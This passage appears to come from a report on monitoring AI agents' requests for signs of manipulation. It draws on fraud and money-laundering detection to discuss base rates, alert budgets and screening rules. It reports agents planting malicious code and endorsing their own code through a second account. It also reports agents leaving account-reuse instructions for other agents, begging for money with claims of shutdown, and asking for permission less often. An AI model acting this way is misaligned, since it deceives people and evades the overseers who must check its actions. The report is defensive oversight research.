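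Test sets don't show the base rate either, because researchers fill them with the cases they want to study. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts in which users or outsiders try to get an agent to do harm. In the main set of attacks that split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps, half the transcripts are harmful. They avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the share of harmful cases, and instead report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10 per cent. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but 10 per cent is far too high for rare events. A monitor with 89 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false-positive rate would have a precision of about 90 per cent on a test set where half the transcripts were harmful. On the 100,000 daily requests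 in the example, it would raise 10,000 false alerts and have a precision of 0.02 per cent.

Counting a monitor's alerts is a poor way to estimate the base rate when manipulation is rare, because nearly all the alerts are false. The example monitor flags 0.402 per cent of requests, and would flag 0.4 per cent if no agent manipulated anyone. The operator could subtract the expected false alerts, but would need to know the false-positive rate almost exactly. An operator who believed it was 0.39 per cent when it was 0.4 per cent would conclude that one request in 7,500 was manipulative, nearly seven times the true rate. The same problem could affect Sharma and colleagues' figures. Their rating model was within one severity level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but when fewer than one conversation in 1,000 is severe, a small number of moderate conversations wrongly rated as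 severe could make up much of the severe total.

People could read a random sample of requests instead, but if one in 50,000 is manipulative, they would have to read about 150,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For now, the best an operator can do is calculate precision for several base rates, perhaps from one in 1,000 down to one in 50,000, and check that the monitor would still be usable at the lowest rate.

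### Counting messages, sessions or agents

The base rate also depends on what the operator counts. Bolton and Hand cite figures from 2000 in which about 8 in 10,000 card transactions were fraudulent, but only 4 in 10,000 of the accounts active in a month had any fraud. The rate by transaction was probably higher because thieves use a stolen card as fast as they can, so each defrauded account has many fraudulent transactions.

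With agents, grouping requests will more often raise the base rate. Suppose the 100,000 requests in the example come from 5,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and the two manipulative requests are in different sessions. The base rate is then one in 2,500 sessions, 20 times the rate for single requests. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs, but all 10 runs used two of the seven models. An operator needs the rate per request to decide whether to hold back a message, and the rate per model to choose which model to use.

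A higher base rate does not guarantee better precision, because changing the unit from requests to sessions also changes the false-positive rate. If the monitor judges each request separately and its false alarms occur at random, a session of 20 legitimate requests has a 7.7 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The monitor would then flag about 385 legitimate sessions a day, and its precision would be 0.46 per cent, almost unchanged.

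Grouping alerts by session helps when false alarms cluster, as they might when one unusual project sets off the monitor repeatedly. If the 400 false alerts came from only 80 sessions, and reviewers handled each session as one alert, precision would rise to about 2 per cent. It would rise to about 8 per cent if the monitor judged each session as a whole and wrongly flagged only 0.4 per cent of sessions. Nobody knows whether a monitor could achieve that rate, since a long session gives it more chances to find something odd.

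Larger units can also reveal manipulation that no single message shows. Bolton and Hand give the example of American money launderers who split large sums into deposits just under $10,000, the amount at which banks had to report them. A series of such deposits is suspicious even if each one is unremarkable. Bolton and Hand suggest looking for laundering at the level of the transaction, the account, the business and the ring of connected businesses. For agents, the equivalents might be the message, the session, the agent and a group of agents working together. An agent that gains a person's trust over months would be visible only at the agent level.

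But an alert that waits for the whole session may come too late. In card fraud, investigators who receive an alert typically check all the card's recent transactions and block the card if they find fraud (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, 2017). Blocking the card still prevents further losses. A person who has already given an agent a password cannot take it back, so a monitor meant to prevent harm has to evaluate each request when it arrives, using the earlier part of the session as context. Reviewing complete sessions can then catch what the first check missed.

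### Filtering out routine requests first

An operator can also change the base rate by filtering out some requests before they reach the monitor. Removing obvious bad cases lowers the base rate among the requests that remain. Bolton and Hand cite a database of card transactions in which a conventional fraud detector had already cut the share of fraud from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, which made the remaining fraud harder for a later detector to find. Removing routine legitimate requests raises the base rate instead.

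Suppose that 90 per cent of the requests in the example are routine, such as prompts for permission to read a file in the project folder, and that a simple filter lets these skip the monitor while still sending it both manipulative requests. The monitor then receives 10,000 requests a day, of which one in 5,000 is manipulative. If its false-positive rate is still 0.4 per cent, it raises 40 false alerts a day instead of 400, and precision rises from 0.44 per cent to about 4 per cent.

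That is the optimistic case, because routine requests are probably the ones the monitor was least likely to flag by mistake. If all 400 false alerts came from the other 10,000 requests, the false-positive rate on those would be 4 per cent, and precision would be the same as without the filter. Filtering would still reduce computing costs, since the expensive model would read a tenth as many requests, but reviewers would see no difference. An operator can find out which case applies by checking how many of the monitor's existing false alerts the filter would have removed.

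Filters also discard some manipulative requests before they reach the monitor. Sharma and colleagues used a cheaper model to screen out irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90 per cent of those with moderate or severe signs of the problems they studied. If a filter on requests kept 90 per cent of the manipulative ones, and the monitor then caught 89 per cent of those, overall recall would fall to 80 per cent.

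## Setting the number of alerts reviewers can handle

The example monitor raises about 402 alerts a day. Suppose the company has five reviewers, each of whom spends six hours a day on alerts and needs ten minutes for each one. Together they can examine 180 alerts a day, which is their alert budget. Fraud teams design their detectors around such a limit because an alert doesn't help them catch fraud if nobody examines it.

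If the reviewers take alerts in the order they arrive, they will have a backlog of 1,110 after five days, which is more than six days' work. If they try to clear all 402 each day, they will have about four and a half minutes for each and will make more mistakes. If they pick 180 at random, they will see only 40 per cent of the manipulative requests, although the monitor flags 89 per cent. Reviewing the 180 most suspicious would be better, but the monitor would have to give each request a score instead of a yes or no.

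### Ranking the day's cases

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues set the number of daily alerts to k, the number of cases investigators can check in a day. Their detector estimates the probability that each card payment is fraudulent, and the k payments with the highest probabilities that day become the alerts. Alert precision is the share of those k that turn out to be fraud.

In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' worked example, investigators check 100 cards on a day when 50 are fraudulent, and they find 40 of them. The precision is 40/100, or 0.4. Even a perfect detector could have found only 50, for a precision of 0.5, so the normalised score is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. When there are fewer fraudulent cards than checks, as here, the normalised score equals recall.

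This correction matters a lot when manipulation is rare. If agents make two manipulative requests a day and reviewers check 180 alerts, even a perfect monitor would have a precision of only 1.1 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, a manager would have to tell the reviewers to stop after 20 alerts.

Calculating the normalised score requires the total number of fraudulent cards, which a bank learns only after customers have had time to dispute payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore recommend plain precision for day-to-day use and the normalised score for tests on past data. People deceived by an agent may never complain, so an operator may be able to calculate the normalised score only on test cases with known answers.

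A monitor also cannot wait until evening to rank the day's requests, because people are waiting for the agents' messages. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues acknowledge that real fraud systems raise alerts as payments arrive. An operator could look at the past month, find the score that about 180 requests a day exceeded, and use it as the threshold. The operator would need to raise that threshold as the number of requests grew.

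Setting a target for precision instead can leave reviewers with too little to do. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, call capacity "the binding constraint", but they set their detector's threshold so that about 90 per cent of alerts would be correct. On 1.43 million synthetic transactions, about 0.1 per cent of which were laundering, their best single model raised only 72 alerts, 64 of them correct, and missed more than nine in ten of the laundering transactions. A team able to check 1,000 cases would have had time for over 900 more.

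### Grouping alerts for review

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues count cards instead of payments because an investigator who contacts a cardholder checks all the card's recent payments at once. Five alerts on one card therefore take roughly as much work as one, and k should be the number of cards the team can check. Counting payments would also make a detector look better than it is if it flagged twelve purchases by one thief and missed eleven other thieves.

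For agents, it usually makes sense to measure reviewers' workload in sessions, because a reviewer has to read much of a session to judge any one request in it. If 402 alerts came from 150 sessions, the five reviewers might be able to review them all, though a long session would take more than ten minutes.

Grouping also depends on what the operator records. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, Srivastava and Paul (2026) examined records of real payments by agents. Every payment had an identifier for the agent, but only 0.47 per cent had one for the session. An operator with similar records would have to group by agent, which works badly if one agent's identity covers thousands of unrelated jobs.

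A detector that scores each payment separately can also miss a card with several fairly suspicious payments if none of them reaches the top k. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest giving the detector a running record of the card's recent scores. A request monitor could use a similar record for each session, so that four mildly worrying requests in an hour would count for more than a single such request.

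### When a review is worth its cost

Capacity determines how many alerts a team can examine, but not how many are worth examining. For that, an operator needs the cost of a review, c, the harm if a manipulative request succeeds, H, and the chance that a review prevents the harm, s. If the probability that a request is manipulative is p, a review prevents psH of harm on average. It is worth doing when psH is greater than c, or

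p > c / (sH)

If a review costs $5 and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the $10,000 harm from a manipulative request, the threshold is 5 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.1 per cent. The average request in the example has a 0.002 per cent chance of being manipulative, so reviewing requests at random would lose money. The average alert has a 0.44 per cent chance, so it is worth reviewing even though more than 99 per cent of alerts are false.

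The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | Cost of review | Harm | Chance of preventing it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | $5 | $10,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| The same, plus $15 for the user's lost time | $20 | $10,000 | 50% | 0.4% |
| A minor harm | $5 | $500 | 50% | 2% |
| A very serious harm | $5 | $1,000,000 | 50% | 0.001% |

In the last case the threshold is below the base rate, so it would be worth having someone read every request if the company could find enough reviewers. At the other extreme, Srivastava and Paul found that the median payment by agents in their records was $0.007. They assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much, so reviewing a payment of that size would lose money even if it were certainly fraudulent. They conclude that it is worth paying a person to examine an agent after enough evidence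 has built up, but not to examine each payment. They find that this problem largely disappears for payments of more than about 50 cents.

The formula works only if p is a real probability. A monitor's score of 0.9 may just mean "very suspicious", so the operator first has to check how often requests with that score turn out to be manipulative.

When reviewers run out of capacity before they reach the threshold, they leave some worthwhile alerts unread. Suppose that 402 alerts are above the 0.1 per cent threshold, the team examines the top 180, and the next one on the list has a 0.3 per cent chance of being manipulative. Reviewing it would prevent $15 of harm on average and cost $5, so the company should hire another reviewer. It should stop hiring when the chance for the next unread alert falls to 0.1 per cent.

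Until then, reviewers should rank alerts by the harm a review is likely to prevent. A request to delete a customer database might have a 0.5 per cent chance of being manipulative and put $100,000 at risk, while a request to buy a software licence might have a 2 per cent chance and put $1,000 at risk. If a review would stop half of such harms, reviewing the deletion is worth $250 and reviewing the purchase is worth $10. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that training a detector to weigh frauds by their cost can produce many false alarms. With a fixed budget, the number of alerts stays the same but a larger share will be false, and reviewers should know why.

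Whether false alarms are acceptable also depends on who has to act on them. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021) compared seven models that predict which companies have falsified their accounts. Even the best model wrongly flagged more than 100 honest companies for each fraudulent one it caught, and the newer models caught more fraud only by raising more false alarms. All seven were too costly for auditors, but several were worthwhile for regulators, partly because a regulator can open only so many investigations, which limits the cost of false alarms. An alert budget similarly limits the work that a request monitor's false alarms create.

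Using a model as the reviewer could raise capacity, but it may lower the chance that a review prevents harm. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave a language model uncertain cases from a synthetic payment dataset, along with tools for gathering evidence. It was right in 65.0 per cent of cases, compared with 71.7 per cent for the fraud classifier alone. When the two disagreed, the classifier was usually right, and the language model gave a coherent explanation for each of its mistakes.

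### Several detectors and one budget

A request monitor will probably combine several detectors, such as one for threats, one for offers of money and one for claims that the agent's log contradicts. Reviewers may be able to handle the false alarms from any one detector, but the false alarms add up. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each allowed to flag 10 per cent of legitimate traffic, together sent 47 per cent of it to review. The total would have been 10 per cent if all seven had flagged the same cases and 52 per cent if their mistakes had been independent, so their false alarms overlapped only slightly more than they would have by chance.

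Srivastava and Paul avoid this by setting one budget for the whole system. They combine the detectors' results into a single risk score for each case, run the system on legitimate traffic, and choose a threshold that flags at most 10 per cent of it. On separate test traffic, the system flagged 6.5 per cent of legitimate sessions.

An operator could instead give each of the seven detectors a limit of 1.4 per cent, which would also keep the total below 10 per cent. But that would allow a poor detector as many false alarms as a good one. A combined score ranks the alerts with the strongest evidence first, provided the detectors' scores mean roughly the same thing. Otherwise, most of the alerts sent to reviewers will come from a detector that gives high scores too readily. An operator may still want to reserve a few reviews a day for rare but serious manipulation, such as bribery, that would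 seldom reach the top of a combined list.

A system allowed to raise more false alerts does not always catch more fraud. When Srivastava and Paul let their system flag 1 per cent of legitimate traffic, its recall was 26 per cent. Recall rose to 44 per cent at a limit of 5 per cent, stayed there at 10 per cent, and reached 69 per cent at 20 per cent. Even at the 10 per cent limit, the system did no better than chance on eight of the twenty kinds of fraud in the test, including sellers who overcharged by amounts within the normal range of prices.

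These results come from synthetic traffic modelled on real payments, and the detectors looked for payment fraud, not manipulation in requests to people. The budgets are also far too large for the example company, where even 1 per cent would mean 1,000 false alerts a day. But false alarms should accumulate in the same way in any monitor with several detectors, because the accumulation is simple arithmetic.

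### The crying-wolf model

Operators may be tempted to flag anything doubtful, since a missed case is usually more embarrassing than a false alarm. Banks face the same temptation when reporting suspected money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, uses a mathematical model to show how pressure to report can make the reports useless.

In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be laundering. If the bank pays to monitor the transfer, it sees a suspicious or reassuring sign, which is sometimes wrong. It then decides whether to pay to report the transfer. The government sees whether the bank reported the transfer, but not the sign, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

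An invented example shows what happens as fines rise. Suppose 1 per cent of transfers are laundering and the sign is right 90 per cent of the time. Monitoring a transfer costs $10, filing a report costs $100, and the government proves one in ten unreported cases of laundering.

- With a fine below about $23,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring, so it reports nothing.
- With a fine between about $23,000 and $892,000, it monitors every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones. About 8 per cent of its reports are correct.
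- With a fine above about $892,000, it reports every transfer. A transfer with a reassuring sign has only a 0.11 per cent chance of being laundering, but even that small chance makes the expected fine larger than the $100 cost of a report.

When the bank reports everything, only 1 per cent of its reports are correct, and the government learns no more than it would from a list of all transfers. In Takáts's full model, where the government also adjusts its effort to the evidence, prosecutions first rise as fines increase, then fall back to where they started. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank still pays for monitoring and reporting.

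Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of false alarms. The fee matters because, if reporting is too cheap compared with monitoring, any fine large enough to make a bank monitor will also make it report everything. Takáts therefore expects technology that makes reporting cheaper to worsen the problem. A practitioner quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to increase the number of reports without necessarily improving them.

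The American evidence loosely fits Takáts's model. Fines by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' reports rose steeply, while prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. A few years of national totals can't rule out other causes, though. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks in Italy filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the model, in which moderate pressure helps and only excessive pressure does damage, but it means a rise in reports alone is not evidence of crying wolf.

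A company that blames its monitoring team for every missed case and never for a false alarm gives the team the same incentives as a heavily fined bank. The company could charge the team a fee for reviewers' time, much like the one in Takáts's model. Unlike the government in that model, it could also have the monitor send reviewers its score and the evidence for each alert, so that they can start with the strongest cases even when there are too many alerts.

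### Alerts and reports at banks

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. Britain received 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* shows that banks submitted 725,382 of them through the agency's new online portal.

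These are the cases that remain after banks have reviewed their alerts. Official figures for alerts are hard to find, but the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large American banks. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. That is very roughly one inquiry for every 600 alerts. The survey is old, and the institute represents banks, which want lighter rules. The 4 per cent also leaves out any reports that law enforcement used without contacting the bank.

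Nobody knows the true precision of the reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes an official audit that found that American law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect the outcome of cases. The time each report takes is also disputed. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, financial trade bodies cite a survey in which banks spent 21.41 hours on each report, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. If an operator were equally unsure how long a review takes, its threshold for reviewing a request could be wrong by a factor of ten.

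Reports can still be useful when nobody acts on them immediately. According to FinCEN, 11.7 per cent of the investigations opened by the US tax authority's criminal division in 2025 began with a report from a financial institution, usually a suspicious activity report. But in 88.6 per cent, the main suspect already appeared in at least one report, including routine reports of large cash transactions. The reports therefore seem to be more useful as a searchable archive than as a source of new cases. An operator can build such an archive without raising more alerts if it stores the scores of requests it does not flag. A reviewer who later investigates an agent can then look them up.

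The routine cash reports also show that the number of reports can grow when a threshold stays fixed for too long. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a limit that dates from 1972. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million such reports in the ten years to 2023. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) says law enforcement accessed about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's main search system. Adjusting the limit for inflation would have raised it to $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports filed each year since 2014 by at least 90 per cent. An operator that sets a daily budget instead of a permanent threshold would notice this kind of growth much sooner.

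### When asking becomes expensive

False alarms may also lead agents to ask less often. If the monitor holds each flagged request until a reviewer has spent ten minutes on it, the 400 false alerts in the example delay requests by a total of at least 67 hours a day. Users may respond by giving agents broad permission in advance. Developers who reward agents for finishing quickly may train them to ask less without intending to.

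There are no measurements of this effect. The closest support is Takáts's model, in which a bank reports only if the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of reporting. An agent trained to avoid both delays and mistakes might make a similar choice and ask only when acting alone seemed worse than waiting. Longer delays would then stop it from making the requests it considered least important. Some of those requests would matter, because the agent can misjudge the risk. An agent that wrongly believes a database is its own, for example, sees little reason to ask before deleting it.

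Even a small effect from delays could cancel out the monitor's benefit. In the example, the monitor flags 1.78 manipulative requests a day, and reviewers prevent half of the $10,000 harms, which saves $8,900. Reviewing all 402 alerts costs about $2,000, leaving a net benefit of about $6,900. Suppose the delays lead agents to skip 1 per cent of their 100,000 requests and act without asking. If one in 1,450 of these actions does $10,000 of damage that a person would have prevented, the losses equal the net benefit.

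Fewer requests can also be an improvement, depending on which ones disappear. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so many of those prompts probably do little except interrupt them. To check which requests disappear, an operator can run the monitor silently for a few weeks, then turn on the delays for some teams and compare how often their agents ask before actions that are hard to undo. The operator should also check whether users on those teams start granting wider permissions. Developers can reduce the risk by leaving review time out of any measure of speed they use to train the agent.

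## Writing rules for suspicious requests

The example company has time for only 180 reviews a day, so it needs a quick way to pick out the requests most worth reading. The simplest is a rule, an if-then test written by a person. Banks use such rules alongside trained models, and how they divide the work between the two is a useful starting point for monitoring agents' requests.

### The five layers of a card-fraud system

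Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe five layers of control, modelled on their industrial partner's system. The first is the payment terminal, which queries the card company's server to check whether the PIN is right, how many attempts the customer has made, whether the card is active, and whether the payment is within the balance and spending limit. The server responds in milliseconds, and a failed check ends the payment. These checks are good at stopping invalid payments but not at stopping a thief who knows the PIN. The nearest equivalent for agents is a permission system that blocks tools the agent isn't allowed to use.

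Blocking rules also run before the bank authorises the payment. One might block any internet payment made through an unsecured website. (Real rules are confidential, so the published examples are invented but realistic.) Investigators base these rules only on the details of the payment, not on the customer's history, so that they run quickly. If any rule matches, the bank refuses the payment, but the card keeps working.

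Scoring rules run just after authorisation, when the system has added context such as the customer's average spending and the place of the last purchase. A scoring rule rates how suspicious a payment is but doesn't refuse it. For example, it might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook, scoring is quick enough for the bank to block the card before the thief uses it again. A request monitor has to be quicker, because it must finish scoring before it delivers the message.

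The trained model uses the same information as the scoring rules but weighs many details at once, so it can find patterns that no investigator has thought of. Investigators, the last layer, call cardholders about the alerts and record which were fraud. They also write the rules, adding one when a new kind of fraud appears and removing those that raise too many false alarms.

Some systems run the model before the rules. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes online merchants whose model scores each payment. Written rules then use the score and other details to accept the payment, decline it or send it to a reviewer. Each rule has a priority, and when several match, the one with the highest priority decides. Accept rules could be valuable for agents too. An operator could use a high-priority rule to let through every request to read a file in the project folder, even if the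 request's wording matches lower-priority rules.

### Blocking rules and scoring rules

A blocking rule must almost never be wrong, because nobody reviews its decisions before they take effect. The example company's agents send 100,000 requests a day, of which two are manipulative. A rule that wrongly blocked one in 10,000 legitimate requests would stop ten legitimate requests a day and at most two manipulative ones.

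When manipulation is that rare, suspicion alone can hardly justify a blocking rule. Such a rule works better when it forbids a way of asking that honest agents don't need. For example, the monitor could refuse any message that asks a person to type a password into a chat, and direct the agent to the company's password vault instead. This would delay an honest agent by a few seconds, so the rule would do little harm even if every request it stopped were honest.

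Blocking also makes mistakes harder to find. At one of the merchants that Aparício and colleagues studied, the system automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as investigators or customers confirmed as fraud, and nobody checked whether the declined payments were genuine. An operator that blocks requests should have someone read a sample of the blocked ones.

A scoring rule can be wrong much more often, because it only has to make manipulation more likely than it was before. Suppose a rule matches 30 per cent of manipulative requests and 3 per cent of legitimate ones. A match then multiplies the odds of manipulation by ten. If several such rules make independent mistakes, their effects multiply:

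| Rules that match | Chance that the request is manipulative |
|---|---|
| None checked yet | 1 in 50,000 |
| One | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Two | about 1 in 500 |
| Three | about 1 in 50 |

In the earlier example, a $5 review was worth its cost when the chance of manipulation exceeded one in 1,000. It would therefore take two matches to justify a review.

Real rules are unlikely to be independent. During an outage, an honest agent might ask for a password, call the matter urgent and propose switching off an alarm in the same message. Before relying on combined scores, an operator should count how often pairs of rules match the same ordinary requests. Card investigators set their scores by judgement, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call arbitrary, and different experts write different rules.

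### The RentAHuman study

Mehta and Deshkumar came closest to directly testing written rules on agents' requests. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after RentAHuman opened, they downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks. Of the 99 that came through programmatic channels, 52 used the site's ordinary programming interface and 47 used MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Some of these posters were almost certainly running software unattended; one account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds between them.

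Two coders independently labelled every task as relevant to security or not, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse:

- reconnaissance and verification, such as photographing a glacier with GPS data attached (12 tasks)
- account fraud, such as opening email accounts in bulk (8)
- fake social media engagement (5)
- sign-ups through referral links, mostly to cryptocurrency exchanges (5)
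- impersonating someone at work or in job interviews (4)
- help with one-time login codes (1).

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven rules, using keyword patterns and simple thresholds, and applied them to the same 303 tasks.

| Rule | Tasks flagged | Of which abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Words about creating accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Signs of shared passwords | 4 | 4 |
| Contact or payment outside the site | 18 | 18 |
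| Words about login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Paying for social media follows | 5 | 5 |
| At least one rule | 52 | 51 |

On these figures, 98 per cent of the flagged tasks were abusive, and the rules caught every task the coders had marked. There are good reasons to doubt these results.

Mehta and Deshkumar say they wrote the rules after finishing the labels to avoid circularity. This mostly kept the rules from influencing the labels, although the coders confirmed two borderline tasks as abusive after the rules had flagged them. But Mehta and Deshkumar already knew which tasks were abusive when they wrote the rules, so they could have fitted the rules to those tasks. Only a test on new tasks would show whether the rules work on others. Mehta and Deshkumar also left obvious test posts and spam out of the false positives,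 although a reviewer would still have to deal with any that the rules flagged.

The counts are also inconsistent. The six classes contain at most 35 tasks, but the rules supposedly caught 51 abusive ones. The rule for many places at a low price supposedly flagged 34 abusive tasks. It could not have flagged any impersonation or login-code tasks, because these never offered more than one place, and the other four classes contain only 30 tasks in total. At least four of the 34 must therefore belong to no listed class. If only the 35 classified tasks were abusive, the seven rules together would have a precision of at most 67 per cent and a false-positive rate of at least 6 per cent.

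The reported agreement between the coders has a similar problem. Mehta and Deshkumar give a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.86 for the first round of labels, but they also report 24 disagreements. If each coder marked about 51 tasks, that many disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.72, and no division of the labels could raise it above about 0.84. The coders still agreed on 92 per cent of tasks, so the labels are probably usable, but the published statistics need correcting.

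Even taken at face value, the result would not carry over to a workplace. About one task in six was abusive, which makes high precision much easier to reach than when one request in 50,000 is manipulative. Mehta and Deshkumar report a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent, which is one mistake among all 303 tasks. The rate is 0.4 per cent among the 252 legitimate tasks, but one mistake is too few to measure it well. If the tasks were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 2.2 per cent, or between 10 and 2,200 false alerts a day at the example company.

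Many of the posters were probably human. Two-thirds of the tasks came through the website, including the account-creation and interview jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar quote. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that both people and agents write requests there. The scores for the rules cover all 303 tasks together, so they don't show how well the rules worked on the 99 from programmatic channels.

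The labels also cover jobs that show no clear sign of manipulation. When an automated system paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, the coders counted the job as reconnaissance. They did the same with the request to meet someone in Barcelona, which turned out to be for delivering a cold soft drink. Either job could serve a harmful plan, but neither posting contains an obvious lie or any pressure. Older marketplaces likewise forbid some jobs even when the poster is honest about them. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* bars asking workers for their email addresses or phone numbers, and Airtasker cancels tasks that ask for fake reviews, likes or follows.

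The most likely manipulation in the study was a promise of payment. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 tasks posters had marked as completed, 35 listed no hired worker. Some of these may be innocent, since posters can close a task at any time. But a poster who never meant to pay could use the same words as one who did, so a rule would have to check the poster's history to catch this, much as a bank's scoring rules use a customer's past payments.

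The study shows that simple rules can find crude abuse when nobody is trying to hide it. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the low number of false positives to how crude the abuse was, and more than half of the tasks date from the site's first five days. The marketplace has since grown from about 539,000 registered workers to more than 787,000 profiles, according to RentAHuman. Futurism's *Just Like Him* reports that one of its founders proposed to deal with scams by selling a verification badge for $10 a month. A badge is a poor substitute for reading the tasks, since Mehta and Deshkumar found a "certified" badge on several of the postings they considered problematic.

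### Five rules for requests at work

An operator could start with the five rules below. Each would catch some kinds of manipulation but would also flag honest requests. The last column gives a narrower version of each rule that should raise fewer false alarms. Nobody has tested these rules on real requests.

| The agent or its message... | A legitimate request it would flag | A narrower version |
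|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password, key or login code | An agent asks an engineer for the missing key to a test server | Asks for it in a message instead of through the password vault |
| Asks to move to a private channel | An agent finds salaries in a shared folder and asks to tell the personnel manager privately | Asks to move to a service the company does not record |
| Urges secrecy or haste | An agent says that the online shop is down and losing orders | Gives a deadline that no company record supports, or asks the person not to tell the security team |
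| Asks to switch off a safeguard | An agent asks to pause a virus scanner that is blocking an approved update | Has no approved maintenance job, or gives no time for switching the safeguard back on |
| Relies on a new identity to vouch for it | A contractor in her first week approves the agent's code | Relies on an account that someone created after the agent made the request |

The broad rule on credentials would overwhelm the reviewers. In Anthropic's sample of Claude Code sessions, 12 per cent of stops were to get missing credentials or access. If the example company's requests had the same mix, the rule could match up to 12,000 requests a day. The narrower version could work as a blocking rule, provided the vault is easy to use.

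Moving to a private channel is much more suspicious on a marketplace than in an office. The study's rule against outside contact flagged 18 tasks that sent workers to WhatsApp, Telegram or Snapchat, and the coders labeled all of them abusive. Colleagues switch between email, chat and calls all day, so where they move a conversation matters more than the fact that they moved it. During the AISI incident, the agent that tried to plant malicious code also sent people messages and files through an online file-transfer service, to try to get them or their coding tools to run the contents. A rule about unrecorded services could have matched those messages regardless of their content, but only if the monitor covered that service.

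Many honest requests are urgent, so urgency should add little to a score by itself, though it can be a sign of manipulation. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents begging for $20 and saying they would be shut down without it, with some pretending to be children. A rule that flags threats of shutdown next to requests for money would match these messages. It would also match an honest agent telling its manager that a paid service will stop tomorrow unless someone renews it, so a reviewer would need to check the renewal date.

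Requests to switch off safeguards should have the lowest threshold for review because a wrong approval can do so much harm. With $1 million at stake and the earlier assumptions about reviews, a review is worth its cost even if only one such request in 100,000 is manipulative. If only a few of these requests arrive each day, an operator could send them all to reviewers.

The rule about new identities comes from the AISI incident, in which the agent used a second account to endorse its own code. Checking an account's age is easy but not enough. Another agent in the same tests left instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. It would be better to also check whether the supposed reviewer has ever logged in from a machine the agent controls. The company can check this for its own staff but usually not for strangers on a public site.

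### What rules do well and where they fail

Rules can run on every request without a noticeable delay, and they cost almost nothing compared with having a large model read each message. They also show the reviewer why a request was flagged. If an alert came from a rule about new accounts, the reviewer knows to start with the account's history, which may save several of the ten minutes a review takes.

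The greatest advantage of rules for screening agents' requests is that they need no training data. Hardly anyone has a collection of real manipulative requests, but an operator can write a rule from one well-documented incident and have it running the same day. Rules are therefore a sensible first layer, even if the operator plans to add a learned detector later.

Investigators can write rules only for tricks they already know. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues add that scoring rules work only for patterns involving a few details. An agent that persuades someone slowly, over many messages, might therefore never match a rule about any single message. A rule can also miss a known trick if the agent words it differently.

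Subtle language is even harder for rules to catch. No keyword reliably separates "a real team player would have approved by now" from ordinary praise for teamwork, and a rule against "team player" would mostly flag harmless text. Omissions leave no words to match. Rules therefore work best on facts that a program can look up, such as when someone created an account or whether the log shows a failed test. Even then, to catch a false claim that tests passed, a program would have to recognise the many ways of wording it.

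Rules also need upkeep, because a rule that was accurate when someone wrote it may later flag only legitimate cases. Aparício and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai tested how many rules two online merchants needed. At one, they could switch off about half of the 193 rules and still keep at least 95 per cent of the original recall. At the other, they could switch off about 80 per cent without losing performance. However, switching off every optional rule at the first merchant let too much fraud through.

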